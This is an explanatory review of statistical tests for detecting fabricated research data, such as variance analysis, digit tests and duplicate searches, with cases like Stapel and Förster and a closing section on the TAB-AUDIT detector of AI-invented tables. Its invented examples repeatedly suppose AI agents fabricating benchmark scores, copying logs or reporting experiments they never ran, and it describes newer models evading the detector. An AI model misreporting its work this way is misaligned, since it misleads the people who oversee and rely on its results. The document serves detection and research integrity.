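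The closest AI counterpart is to recompute a benchmark's margin of error. In an invented example, an agent reports 130 correct answers out of 150, with a 95% confidence interval from 86% to 87.4%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that Baygin and colleagues recommend, gives about 80% to 91%. The agent's interval is far too narrow if it is meant to account for chance in which questions were in the test. It could be right if it covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions, so the checker has to find out which one the agent meant.

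### Groups that are too alike

Variance analysis looks for groups whose spreads are too similar to have arisen by chance, whereas the tests so far look for figures that contradict each other. If a measurement follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the standard deviations of samples of n people typically vary by about σ/√(2n). The three standard deviations in Sanna's hot sauce experiment (25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 grams) have a pooled value of 25.11. With 15 people per group, they would typically vary by about 25.11/√30, or 4.58 grams, but they varied by only 0.54 grams.

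Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times to find out how unusual this was. Each simulation drew 15 values per group from a bell curve with that group's reported mean and a standard deviation of 25.11, then measured how much the three groups' standard deviations varied. Only 1.3% of the simulations produced standard deviations as similar as the reported ones. Hartgerink gives almost the same figure, 1.21%, but mistakenly attributes the three reported standard deviations to Smeesters.

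The simulation favors the researchers because it assumes that the underlying spread is identical in all three groups. If it differed, such similar results would be even less likely. Still, chance alone would produce a result like this in about one experiment in 77, and Simonsohn had run the test because the numbers already looked odd, so he also tested the paper's three experiments together and then looked at other work. He measured how much the spreads varied as a fraction of the variation expected by chance. This fraction was at most 25% in all 17 sets of conditions from Sanna's papers, but in only 4 of 39 sets from other researchers.

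Smeesters was caught because his group averages were too similar. In one experiment, 169 people took a 20-question quiz after receiving instructions in a coloured folder and writing about someone such as Albert Einstein or the model Kate Moss. Smeesters's theory predicted high scores in six of the twelve groups and low scores in the other six. The six high averages fell between 11.43 and 12.07. With about 14 people per group, chance should have made them vary by about 0.75, but they varied by 0.23, and the low averages were just as close together. Only 21 of 100,000 simulated experiments had averages this similar.

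When investigators questioned him, Smeesters suggested that he might have marked two of the quiz questions wrongly. Simonsohn points out that this would make the scores noisier and the averages less alike. Most careless mistakes have the same effect, so excessive similarity is more suspicious than an impossible mean. But some mistakes do increase similarity, such as accidentally copying one group's standard deviation into the next column.

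Variance analysis needs several independent groups and has little power with only two or three small ones. It also misses data invented with a random number generator, because the generator supplies the natural variation that people forget to include.

Researchers often train an AI model several times from different random starting points and report the spread of the scores. Suppose an agent compares six methods, trains each five times, and reports standard deviations of 0.41, 0.40, 0.42, 0.41, 0.41 and 0.40 percentage points. By the formula above, standard deviations from five runs should vary by roughly a third of their size, or about 0.13 points, so these are much too uniform. But a checker should check whether the runs were independent before drawing a conclusion. If the six methods are slight variants of one method, trained from the same five starting points, their scores might go up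 and down together and so have similar spreads.

A related test, which John Carlisle applied to medical trials, checks whether the groups in a trial are more alike than random assignment is likely to make them. Trial reports usually include a table comparing the groups' age, weight and so on before treatment. If researchers assigned patients at random, any differences in this table are due to chance, and the p-values for them should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about one in ten above 0.9. Fabricators tend to make the groups match too well, which produces far too many p-values close to 1. Carlisle used the test on 168 papers by the anaesthesia researcher Yoshitaka Fujii, who eventually had 183 papers retracted.

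Hartgerink describes a similar though not identical calculation, the reversed Fisher method. In its simplest form, it combines k p-values into one number:

X = −2 × [ln(1 − p₁) + ln(1 − p₂) + … + ln(1 − pₖ)]

Each term is large when its p-value is close to 1. If the p-values are independent and only chance is at work, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2k. Hartgerink generated ten genuine comparisons between groups of 100 people and ten fabricated ones in which the group averages were nearly identical, such as 49.913 and 49.918. With p-values below 0.05 left out of the formula, X was 18.4 for the genuine set, close to the expected 20, and 118.0 for the fabricated set.

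Independence is hard to satisfy because taller patients tend to be heavier, so two groups that happen to match on height will probably match on weight too. Some trials also deliberately balance the groups on age or sex, which makes them more alike than chance would. The test cannot detect fraud if the assignment was genuine and someone altered only the results after treatment, or if a fabricator invented all the patients first and then split them at random.

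An AI version of this test could check experiments in which an agent claims to have divided prompts at random between two models. Suppose the two sets of prompts match almost perfectly in average length, number of questions, share of code and a dozen other features. A random split would leave some noticeable differences, so the agent may have balanced the sets on purpose without mentioning it, or it may never have split the prompts.

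### Digits

In many collections of numbers, the first digit is much more often 1 than 9. The Newcomb–Benford law, usually called Benford's law, gives the probability of each first digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

This gives 30.1% for 1, 17.6% for 2 and only 4.6% for 9. For example, something that grows at a steady rate has to double to get from 1,000 to 2,000, but needs to grow by only 11% to get from 9,000 to 10,000, so it spends much more time on numbers that begin with 1.

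Benford's law applies only under strict conditions, which Hartgerink thinks social science research rarely meets. The numbers must have a true zero and range very widely, for example from 1 to 1,000,000, with no cut-off and no preference for round numbers. Adult heights in centimetres don't follow the law, because almost all begin with 1. Some studies also suggest that people can invent numbers that follow it.

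Last digits are more useful. The final digit of a precise measurement is mostly noise, so all ten digits should appear about equally often. People who invent numbers often favour some digits over others. The usual check is a chi-squared test, which adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the ten digits. In a column of 200 numbers, each final digit should appear about 20 times. Suppose someone inventing the column thinks 0 and 5 look fake, and uses each of them only 4 times and every other digit 24 times. The sum is 2 × 256/20 + 8 × 16/20 = 32, and chance produces a value that high less than once in 1,000 times. Hartgerink gives a minimum of 50 numbers for this test and 45 for the first-digit test.

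A checker also needs a reason to expect equal frequencies. *Statistical analysis of numerical preclinical radiobiological data* suggests getting that reason from a model of the measurement, a simulation of the experiment, or honest data of exactly the same kind. The study examined years of cell counts from one radiation biology laboratory. One researcher's last digits were unevenly distributed, and the last two digits were equal, as in 155 or 288, more often than the expected 10% of the time. Neither pattern appeared in the counts of nine colleagues who had followed the same or similar procedures.

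The study also tested for a shortcut in inventing data. Researchers in this field count the surviving colonies of cells in three dishes and use the average. The easiest way to invent three counts that average 100 is to write down 100 and then go up and down by about the same amount, as in 91, 100 and 109. The average was itself one of the three counts in 690 of the 1,343 triples from the researcher under suspicion, but in only 109 of the 572 from other researchers.

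Real triples sometimes contain their own average too. The study's calculation of how often this happens assumes that the counts in all three dishes vary randomly around the same expected number (technically, that they follow a Poisson distribution). The probability is then about 26% for an expected count of 20, less than 14% for 100, and never more than 42%. Even if it had been 42% for every triple, the chance of getting 690 or more such triples would have been less than 3 in a trillion.

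Digit tests work poorly on benchmark scores. On a 200-question benchmark, every score is a multiple of 0.5%, so the last digit is always 0 or 5 when scores are reported to one decimal place. A table of genuine scores would therefore fail the digit test. Training logs are more suitable because they contain thousands of measurements with many decimal places.

### Comparison with other data

Correlation tests check whether measurements are related as they are in real data. In reaction-time experiments, for example, slower average times usually go with more variable times. A checker can collect genuine studies that use the same measure, see how strong the correlation usually is, and compare the suspicious study with them. In Hartgerink's invented example, published correlations average 0.12 and vary by about 0.1 from study to study. A correlation of 0.2 in a new study would be ordinary, but one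 of 0.5 would exceed more than 99.9% of the others.

Simonsohn found a second relation of this kind in Smeesters's T-shirt data. People who give a round price for one shirt tend to give a round price for the other. When Simonsohn asked the question himself, the correlation was 0.62, but in Smeesters's data it was −0.04. Someone inventing prices might remember to make the two amounts similar but not think about whether both should be round.

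Correlation tests usually need raw data and comparison data from a similar group of people. A fabricator can also defeat them easily by changing a few values in a real dataset, because most of the original relations remain.

Made-up results for two AI models may show too few shared errors. Suppose an agent reports that two models each got 80% of the same questions right, and includes a table of their individual answers. If the agent filled in each model's column separately at random, both models would be wrong on about 4% of the questions (20% × 20%). Some questions are usually harder for both models, so real results should show a larger overlap.

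An effect can also be suspicious if it is much larger than other studies of the same effect have found. To compare studies that use different measures, a checker first converts their results to a common scale, such as a correlation r between 0 and 1. A t-value with df degrees of freedom is converted with the formula r = √(t²/(t² + df)), so Hartgerink's example of t(59) = 3.55 gives r = 0.42. If a reasonable number of earlier studies found correlations of at most 0.2, a new one of 0.8 deserves a closer look.

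Measurement error sets a more principled limit on how large an effect can be. The reliability of a questionnaire is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. If two questionnaires each have a reliability of 0.8, scores on one can explain at most about 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the variation in the other, because nothing can predict the noise. Some of Stapel's papers reported effects above this kind of limit, and some effects explained up to 95% of the variation.

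Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key have much the same effect as noise in a questionnaire. If 5% of the key is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A reported score of 99% would suggest that the model had seen the key in training, or that someone had made up the score without running the test.

Comparing a result with earlier ones is less reliable than checking it against this kind of limit. A real breakthrough will look suspicious, and in AI a score that was implausible last year may be ordinary today. The earlier results may also be wrong. When most published studies of ego depletion reported positive findings, someone could have fabricated a study with a typical effect and attracted no attention.

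### Duplicates

A search for duplicates exposed Stapel. In this test, a program compares every row of a dataset with every other row, or looks for blocks of cells that appear twice. The difficult part is deciding how many matches to expect by chance. Suppose 200 people answer ten questions with five options each. If they answered at random, any two people would have about a 1 in 10 million chance of giving identical answers. There are 19,900 pairs, so the chance of even one match is about 1 in 500. With only five questions, about six pairs would match by chance.

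Matches are more common in real answers than in random ones because many people tick the same popular options. A checker should therefore compare the number of matches with the number in similar honest data. Matches between measurements with many decimals are better evidence because they rarely happen by accident, and long runs of them in the same order almost never do.

The same idea applies to images. Biologists often publish photographs of Western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein is in a sample. A fabricator may reuse a band from another experiment after flipping it or changing the contrast. An exact file comparison would miss this, so a checker has to look for matching shapes and background specks, by eye or with software. Motulsky notes that Heathers's handbook includes such visual checks alongside the calculations, because trained people can spot duplicated blots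 and hand-drawn graphs. If a model generates an image from scratch, there is no original to match it to.

In AI research, a checker could look for runs that should differ but don't. For example, an agent might report training a model from three different random starting points and provide three logs that agree to the sixth decimal at every step. It has probably copied one log or run the same program three times without changing the starting point. The second is an innocent mistake and easy to make, but in either case the paper reports three results when it has only one.

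### What each test can reach

Most of these tests find numbers that are impossible or implausible. Duplicate searches can also reveal a mismatch with the records, for instance when a figure is a copy of one filed under another experiment. Nearly all of the tests miss work that is coherent but false. The partial exception is the comparison of effect sizes, because it uses information from outside the paper. For example, the retailer's 1,099% return on advertising would probably look much too high beside other estimates of advertising returns. That would be a reason to recheck the analysis, but it wouldn't reveal that the budget rule was the problem.

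| Test | Data it needs | Kinds of wrong result it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM and GRIMMER | Mean, standard deviation and number of people, for whole-number scores | Impossible |
| Joint check of benchmark scores | Several scores, the make-up of the test set and the method of averaging | Impossible |
| SPRITE and CLOSURE | Mean, standard deviation, number of people and range of the scale | Impossible, implausible |
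| Statcheck | Test value, degrees of freedom and p-value | Impossible |
| Variance analysis | Standard deviations (or means) and sizes of several groups | Implausible |
| Carlisle's test | Comparison of randomly assigned groups before treatment | Implausible |
| Digit tests | At least about 50 individual numbers of a suitable kind | Implausible |
| Correlation tests | Usually raw data, plus honest data for comparison | Implausible |
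| Effect-size tests | Test results, plus other studies or a known limit | Implausible, occasionally coherent but false |
| Duplicate searches | Raw data, images or logs | Implausible, mismatch with the records |

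## How well the tests have caught known fraud

Forensic tests have helped expose several famous frauds. These cases don't show how many other frauds the tests would miss or how much honest work they would flag, because people mostly write about a test when it has caught someone. To measure both, researchers need samples of work already known to be fabricated and work already known to be genuine. Only a few researchers have had such samples, and their results are more mixed than the famous cases suggest.

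### The famous cases

The case against Jens Förster, a social psychologist then at the University of Amsterdam, was almost entirely statistical. One of his papers reported 12 experiments, each with a control group and two other groups that were supposed to score above and below it. A whistleblower noticed that the control group's average was always almost exactly halfway between the other two. If the low group averaged 2 and the high group 6, for example, the control group would average very close to 4. Even if the true effect were that regular, chance should have moved the averages, because each group had only about 20 people. The whistleblower put the probability of such regular results at less than 1 in 179 million.

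*Fake-Data Colada* (Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, 2014) compared Förster's paper with 100,000 simulated papers, generously assuming that the true control average was exactly halfway between those of the low and high groups. Förster's control averages missed the midpoint by only 2.3% of the distance between the two groups, on average, and no simulated paper came that close. The strength of the effect also varied less between experiments than in any simulated paper.

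Nelson and Simonsohn then looked for innocent explanations. Researchers who try many analyses and report only the best tend to get p-values just under 0.05, but every p-value in this paper was below 0.0008. A copying mistake would have had to recur in many separate experiments. Förster defended the paper, but a university committee concluded that misconduct had occurred.

Simonsohn's cases against Smeesters and Sanna also started from published numbers. More often, someone becomes suspicious first and the formal test comes later. In 2000, Peter Kranke and two colleagues wrote to a journal that the data from Fujii's anaesthesia trials were "incredibly nice", because the rates of side effects were so similar across groups. Fujii went on publishing for another decade, and Carlisle's analysis, which calculated how improbable the data were, did not appear until 2012.

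The case of Francesca Gino, who studied dishonesty at Harvard Business School, began in a similar way. Zoé Ziani, then a doctoral student, doubted one of Gino's findings and later took concerns about Gino's work to Simonsohn, Nelson and their colleague Joseph Simmons. They examined the data files behind four of Gino's papers. In one file, some rows were out of sequence, and those rows supported the hypothesis unusually strongly. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data.

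In a 2012 review of scientific frauds, Stroebe and colleagues found that whistleblowers with inside information had exposed most of them. The successes of forensic tests are therefore weaker evidence of what the tests could do alone, because papers that a colleague has already reported are much more likely than average to be fabricated. Investigators have also often chosen the test after seeing the pattern it measures.

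Surveys of duplicated images don't have this problem, because they don't start from a tip. In 2016 Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang published a search of 20,621 biomedical papers from 40 journals. Bik compared the images by eye, and a problem counted only if the other two agreed with her. They found inappropriate duplication in 3.8% of the papers, and judged that at least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation, such as a rotated or altered copy. A check can therefore find many problems in ordinary papers that have already passed peer review. But the survey couldn't measure how much image fraud it missed, because a fabricator who relabels an unpublished image leaves no visible duplicate.

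### Psychologists paid to fabricate data

The most careful measurements come from two experiments in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), by Hartgerink and three colleagues. They paid researchers to fabricate data and compared it with genuine data on the same questions.

The first experiment used the anchoring effect, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether African countries made up more or less than 10% of the United Nations, then asked them to estimate the share. The average estimate was 25%, compared with 45% when the first question mentioned 65% instead.

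Hartgerink and colleagues had genuine results from 36 laboratories for four estimation questions, such as the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. They emailed 1,000 psychologists to request fabricated results and received 39 sets. Each participant invented averages and standard deviations for men and women who had supposedly seen a low or a high number, with 25 people in each group. The results had to show an anchoring effect but no difference between the sexes, and a spreadsheet immediately showed whether they did. Participants could earn a $30 gift card, and the three whose results best evaded the tests earned another $50.

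The second experiment used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's letters and take longer if the word names a different colour. Each of 28 researchers invented raw data for 25 people, giving every person's average response time and standard deviation in both conditions. They could spend as long as they liked on it before being interviewed about their methods. They earned 100 euros each, and the best three earned another 100. The experiment compared their invented datasets with 21 genuine ones.

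The table gives the AUROC of each test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A range means the team tried several versions of the test or applied it to several measures.

| Test | Anchoring (39 fabricated, 36 genuine) | Stroop (28 fabricated, 21 genuine) |
|---|---|---|
| Too many p-values near 1 | 0.50–0.52 | Not tested |
| Variance analysis, all groups pooled | 0.26–0.54 | Not tested |
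| Variance analysis, only comparable groups pooled | 0.76–0.83 | 1.00 |
| Effect size | 0.73–0.76 | 0.98 |
| Correlations | Not tested | 0.55–0.83 |
| First digits (Benford's law) | Not tested | 0.02–0.55 |
| Last digits | Not tested | 0.38–0.51 |
| Several tests combined | 0.58–0.68 | 0.96 |

Comparing effect sizes, one of the simplest tests to run, worked well in both experiments because the fabricators exaggerated their effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median invented anchoring effect was 0.89 and the median genuine one was 0.66. For each of the four anchoring questions, more than half of the invented effects were larger than all 36 genuine ones. In the Stroop experiment, only 3 of the 28 invented effects fell within the genuine range.

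The results of the variance test depended heavily on how it was applied. The team originally planned to pool the standard deviations from all four anchoring questions, which treats distances in miles and numbers of babies as if they should vary by the same amount. One version of this test flagged none of the 75 datasets and another flagged all 75. When the team grouped only the standard deviations that should have been similar, the test caught 9 of the 39 fabricated sets and flagged none of the genuine ones. They developed this version after seeing the first one fail, so it needs confirmation on new data.

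In the Stroop experiment, variance analysis ranked every fabricated dataset as more suspicious than every genuine one. But with the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the test would have flagged all 49 datasets, including the 21 genuine ones. A checker would have had to look at genuine Stroop data first to choose a threshold that separated the two groups. Hartgerink and colleagues therefore decline to recommend any general threshold.

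Digit tests failed to distinguish fabricated data from genuine data. Average response times are mostly a few hundred milliseconds, so they don't follow Benford's law, and the Benford test flagged the averages in every genuine dataset. The invented averages followed the law more closely than the real ones, which is why the AUROC fell almost to zero. The last-digit test flagged at most 2 of the 28 fabricated datasets, and 2 of the 21 genuine ones. The participants were good at inventing evenly distributed last digits, although Hartgerink and colleagues had expected people to be bad at it.

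Gregory Eckhartt and Graeme Ruxton are more optimistic about digit tests. They recommend Benford's law for checking datasets, and University of St Andrews' *Accountants' tricks can help identify cheating scientists, says new St Andrews research* (2023) quotes Eckhartt as saying that "anyone can go and question the truthfulness of many sets of data". Studies in medicine, accounting and biology have used the law to separate fabricated work from genuine work. These findings are compatible with the Stroop result, because some kinds of data follow the law and others don't. But "anyone" sounds too hopeful, since a person who doesn't know whether their data should follow the law could easily accuse an honest researcher.

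The failure of the p-value test is more surprising, because similar calculations had helped in the Stapel and Förster investigations. Hartgerink and colleagues suggest that the test failed because their participants could see each p-value in the spreadsheet as they worked, and most made it look reasonable. In the Stapel and Förster cases, the investigators tested patterns across several results, such as how close each control average was to the midpoint, which the fabricators had probably never calculated. If this explanation is right, a test works best on a quantity that the fabricator didn't look at.

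Using a random number generator may also help a fabricator avoid detection. In the anchoring experiment, the effect-size test had an average AUROC of 0.60 against the 11 participants who said they had used one and 0.80 against the other 28. In the Stroop experiment, using a generator made no consistent difference. The groups were small, and participants chose whether to use a generator.

Hartgerink and colleagues advise against running these tests automatically on the literature, partly because a test can flag almost everything if its assumptions are wrong. Fabricated data may also look odd in one respect and normal in every other, so passing a test doesn't rule out fabrication. Published studies make a poor comparison group because journals favour large effects, which can make honest results look rather like fabricated ones. The team had to use large replication projects instead. They would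 still use the better tests for screening, provided that someone who doesn't know the screening results then investigates further.

The main weakness of the experiments is that the fabricators weren't real fraudsters. They had less at stake, and most were working on an effect they didn't study themselves. A psychologist who has run Stroop experiments for years might know how large the effect should be. (The team did invite 80 researchers who had published on the Stroop task, but only two took part.)

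### Retracted papers

In the master's thesis *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (York University, Toronto), Crone (2025) tried several tests on 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabricated or falsified data, and compared them with 366 control papers. Crone chose controls with similar topics and methods, from the same journal and year where possible.

The arithmetic tests did not usefully distinguish the retracted papers from the controls. Crone ran GRIM on 1,427 averages, and 98.0% of those in the retracted papers passed, compared with 98.5% in the controls. The pass rates for GRIMMER were 97.6% and 98.5%. Statcheck found fewer mistakes in the retracted papers. Minor p-value errors affected 5.9% of their results and 9.3% of the controls' results, while errors that changed whether a result was significant affected 0.9% and 1.8%. A test for suspicious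 collections of p-values flagged about 3% of the controls and none of the retracted papers.

One likely explanation is that the fraudsters invented or altered individual scores and then calculated the averages normally. Averages of invented whole numbers pass GRIM just as averages of real ones do. If someone had made up the averages themselves for groups of 50, about half would have failed. Crone suggests that fabricators may also check their reporting carefully to avoid attracting attention.

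Crone often had to estimate group sizes, for instance by assuming 12 people per group when a study split 50 people into four groups, and warns that wrong estimates may have made the GRIM results inconclusive. A wrong group size will usually make some correctly reported averages fail the test, so the very low failure rate suggests either that most of the estimates were right or that many groups were too large for GRIM to detect many errors.

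GRIM is still useful for finding mistakes. When its inventors, Brown and Heathers, applied it to 71 articles, about half contained at least one impossible average, and the work led to several corrections. But ordinary errors seem common enough that an impossible average is only weak evidence of fraud.

Effect size again did better. Crone measured it with Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The median was 0.95 in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the controls. (Crone also fitted a statistical model to the difference, but its control-group estimate of 0.71 falls outside its own printed interval of 0.38 to 0.48, so the medians are safer to use.) Where there were enough data, Crone compared individual retracted papers with their own controls and flagged 19 of 36.

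The detection rate was 53%, but the thesis has no matching false positive rate because Crone didn't run the same comparison on control papers. A larger-than-usual effect may come from a stronger experiment, so some honest papers would probably fail too.

The result is also partly circular. Most of the retracted papers were in social or personality psychology, which Crone attributes partly to Stapel. The committees that investigated Stapel used very large effects as one sign of fabrication, so a test for large effects will do well on the papers they identified. Any sample of retracted papers has some version of this problem, because it contains only fraud that someone caught and may miss fabricators who invent modest effects.

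Even with that advantage, the best test missed almost half of the papers. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of such methods, also concludes that their strict requirements often make them impractical.

### Fraud in clinical trials

Large clinical trials suit forensic tests better. Dozens of hospitals follow the same protocol and record the same measurements, so a checker can compare each hospital with all the others. The company running the trial also has the authority to visit a hospital with suspicious data and look at its records.

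de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tested this on a stroke-prevention trial from the early 1990s. It had 7,040 patients at 60 centres, and one centre with 438 patients had committed fraud. Most of those patients were real but never received the trial drugs. The analyst didn't know which centre it was or what it had done. The software ran 838 tests on each centre and combined the results into one score.

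Five centres exceeded the threshold, and the fraudulent one ranked second. Its patients' pulse and blood pressure varied too little, and it had reported serious side effects but no minor ones. (Laboratory analysis in the 1990s had shown that all its blood samples were mixtures of blood from a few people.) The centre that ranked first had an innocent explanation: its patients were older and sicker than average. The other three had less extreme scores and would have deserved a closer look if the trial had still been running.

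The threshold was p < 0.05, so chance alone should flag about three of the 59 other centres, which is close to the actual four false alarms. That number is tolerable in a clinical trial because a false alarm usually leads only to further checks, whereas a public accusation could ruin a scientist's career.

The software could also have found the fraud early, because the centre already exceeded the threshold on the data available by May 1991. The trial's own team became suspicious enough to order a detailed statistical assessment in June 1992, and confirmed the fraud a year later. But this is one trial with one large, rather crude fraud, and the data were already clean. Most of the researchers also worked for the company behind the software.

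Smaller frauds are harder to find. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, planted invented patients in trial data and ran a set of automatic checks. The checks caught patients whose values were all too close to the average, which is a natural way to make an invented patient look ordinary. They missed several other invented patients, either because the data didn't meet the checks' assumptions or because a centre had too few fake patients to stand out.

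Comparing centres also works only if most of the data are sound. De Viron and colleagues warn that their method may miss problems if more than about 20% of the data are affected, because the bad data then start to look normal. A mistake shared by many copies of one AI agent would look normal for the same reason.

*Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 30 reports on ways to find problem sites during a trial, seven of them focused on fraud or misconduct. Twenty-one of the reports tried to measure how well a method worked, but they typically used trials with no known integrity problems, and most gave little information about whether the flagged sites had done anything wrong. Several methods looked accurate, but the evidence for each had gaps or weaknesses.

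### How many warnings would be correct

Earlier, a test that caught 80% of fabricated papers and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones was right in only about one warning in four when 2% of papers were fabricated. Hartgerink and colleagues calculate that even a test that caught every fabricated paper would be right only 29% of the time under those conditions. (Their chapter then says that about one in three detections would be false, but it should be about seven in ten.)

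The improved variance analysis caught 23% of the fabricated anchoring results, so in 1,000 papers with 20 fabrications it would catch about 5. It flagged none of the 36 genuine sets, but that is too few to establish a false positive rate. If the true rate is 1%, the test would also flag about 10 sound papers, and about a third of its warnings would be correct. A rate of 8% is also consistent with no false positives in 36 sets. At that rate, the test would flag about 78 sound papers, and only about 6% of its warnings would be correct.

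The 2% is also uncertain, because it comes from surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to misconduct, and each of them may have published one fabricated paper or many. Retractions for all reasons came to almost 0.1% of published articles in 2022, according to the University of St Andrews, but many fraudulent papers are presumably never retracted. If only 0.1% of papers were fabricated, about one in 60 warnings would be correct from the test that catches 80% of fabricated papers and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

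The test's warnings are much more likely to be correct when it is used only on researchers whose colleagues have reported them. Suppose colleagues report 100 researchers and half of them have fabricated data. The same test would flag 40 of the guilty and two or three of the innocent, so about 94% of its warnings would be correct. This is why forensic tests can be valuable in investigations like Förster's but dangerous for screening everyone.

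Carlisle screened 5,087 medical trials with his test of baseline tables. A strict threshold flagged about 1.6% of the trials that journals had not retracted, or roughly 80 trials, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026). The percentage alone does not show how many of these were fraudulent. Hartgerink and colleagues object that Carlisle had not first validated the method on data known to be genuine. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, show mathematically that it is extremely hard to prove that a baseline table is inconsistent with chance without knowing how its variables are correlated. They treat a suspicious result from their own diagnostic only as a reason to investigate further.

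These calculations assume that people run the test properly, which they often don't. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* describes GRIM checks of the kind that readers post on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. In one example, from a study of a psychological therapy for depression, ten patients had an average of 56.47 on a symptom checklist, which is impossible if the checklist used whole-number scores. But the study also reported a quality-of-life index that may have included weights or fractions, so a GRIM failure there would not show an error.

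A program that ran GRIM on every number in a paper could produce thousands of such false alarms. The commentary recommends reporting instead that the average is impossible if the scores were whole numbers and the sample size is correct. An author can then respond by showing that one of those conditions was false.

### A study that would settle it

The evidence so far suggests that tests of effect size and of variation detect fraud better than arithmetic and digit tests do, at least in psychology. It doesn't show how often even the better tests would be right about an ordinary paper. A convincing study would need far more genuine data. To show with the usual 95% confidence that a test wrongly flags less than 1% of sound work, researchers would have to run it on about 300 genuine datasets without a false alarm. They should take the datasets from several fields and verify where each came from.

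They would then mix in a small, undisclosed number of fabricated datasets. The fabricators should know the subject well, have weeks to work, and be offered a large prize for escaping detection. Some should invent all their data, and others should alter a few values in real data, as Stapel did at first. The analysts would have to commit to their methods and thresholds before seeing any of the datasets.

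A second part would apply the same tests to published papers and then check the original records of some papers that failed and some that passed. Without the papers that passed, nobody could estimate how much real fraud the tests had missed. Cragg and colleagues similarly want evidence that the clinical trial sites a method does not flag are performing well.

AI agents would make the first part much easier. Researchers could have an agent run some experiments and write up others without running them, so they would know for certain which results were real.

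## Whether fabricated AI results carry detectable traces

### Invented tables

Huang and colleagues built TAB-AUDIT, a detector for invented tables. To train and test it, they gathered 1,215 recent language-processing papers written by human researchers and had AI models invent another 1,173. For each fake, a program gave the model the abstracts of several real papers on one topic. The model had to find a gap in that research and write a complete paper about filling it, including tables of results. Nobody ran any experiments, so all the results are made up. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 976 of the fakes, which were used for training and the main test. The newer GPT-5.2 wrote the other 197, which were kept for a separate test.

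TAB-AUDIT's main feature, the gap between how surprising a table's digits and its labels are, relies on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a language model faces at each step. A model that gives every digit a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. For n tokens (the words, word fragments or digits that a model reads one at a time), the formula is:

PPL = exp(−[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]/n)

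Each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A language model called the observer calculates one perplexity for the labels, with the numbers hidden, and another for the digits alone. If z is the digits' perplexity minus the labels' perplexity, then:

mismatch = sign(z) × ln(1 + |z|)

For example, if the digits have a perplexity of 9 and the labels 5, z is 4 and the mismatch is ln 5, or about 1.6. The logarithm keeps a few extreme tables from dominating. TAB-AUDIT also measures each table's shape and patterns in its numbers. It takes the median of each measure over all the paper's tables and gives the paper a single score.

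With all these measures, it reached an AUROC of 0.987 on GPT-4o papers that it had not seen in training. Three doctoral students in computer science managed 0.66 when they judged 50 tables, half of them invented. (The students saw each table by itself, whereas TAB-AUDIT could use all the tables in a paper.)

Huang and colleagues also tested each measure separately, and the table below gives the results for the GPT-4o papers. The last column shows the share of fakes caught at a threshold meant to flag 5% of human papers. The ranges come from using different observers.

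| Measures used | AUROC | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between digits and labels | 0.64–0.79 | 14–21% |
| Perplexity of the labels | 0.84–0.85 | 16–19% |
| Perplexity of the digits | 0.86–0.89 | 19–26% |
| Shape of the tables | 0.96 | 85% |
| All measures together | 0.99 | 93–95% |

These results give only weak support to the theory behind the detector. The mismatch had the lowest AUROC, below the digits or the labels alone, so subtracting one perplexity from the other seems to have lost useful information. The shape of the tables, such as the number of rows and columns, did almost as well as all the features combined, and shape has little to do with whether anyone ran an experiment. One of GPT-4o's tables compares a "Proposed Framework" with a single baseline on two measures, and TAB-AUDIT gave that paper a score of 0.9992 out of 1. A detector that had learned only that GPT-4o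 writes tiny tables would do very well on this test.

The patterns in the numbers are more promising, because GPT-4o's fabricated tables were tidier than human ones. On average, 42% of the columns in GPT-4o's tables rose or fell steadily from top to bottom, compared with 19% in human tables. GPT-4o also repeated values more often and used fewer decimal places. Human tables were about twice as likely to have rows in which one number was the difference between two others, as when a paper reports two scores and the improvement.

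The size of the tables may also explain part of this. Three different numbers in random order rise or fall steadily one time in three, while six do so only one time in 360. A wide row also has more chances to contain a matching difference. If GPT-4o's tables were mostly small, their size alone would account for some of their apparent tidiness.

The collection also lacks AI-written papers about experiments that an AI really ran. Every AI paper in it is fabricated and every human paper counts as genuine, so a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising AI writing habits. It might then flag an honest paper by an AI agent. Someone checking AI agents mainly needs to know whether a result was made up, and the test doesn't separate that from whether an AI wrote it.

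### What happens with a newer model

When Huang and colleagues applied the best version of TAB-AUDIT to the GPT-5.2 papers, the AUROC fell from 0.987 to 0.883. The share of fakes caught at a threshold that only 5% of human papers exceed fell from 93% to 22%. The two measures can differ this much because a fake that scores above 88% of human papers adds a lot to the AUROC but is still below the threshold.

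For the editor with 20 fabricated papers among 1,000, the detector would flag about 53 sound papers at the study's false positive rate of 5.4%. If GPT-4o had written the fakes, the detector would catch about 19 of them, so roughly one warning in four would be correct. If GPT-5.2 had written them, the detector would catch four or five, and about one warning in 13 would be correct. If GPT-5.2 had fabricated half of the 1,000 papers, about 80% of the warnings would be correct, but the detector would still miss 391 of the 500 fakes.

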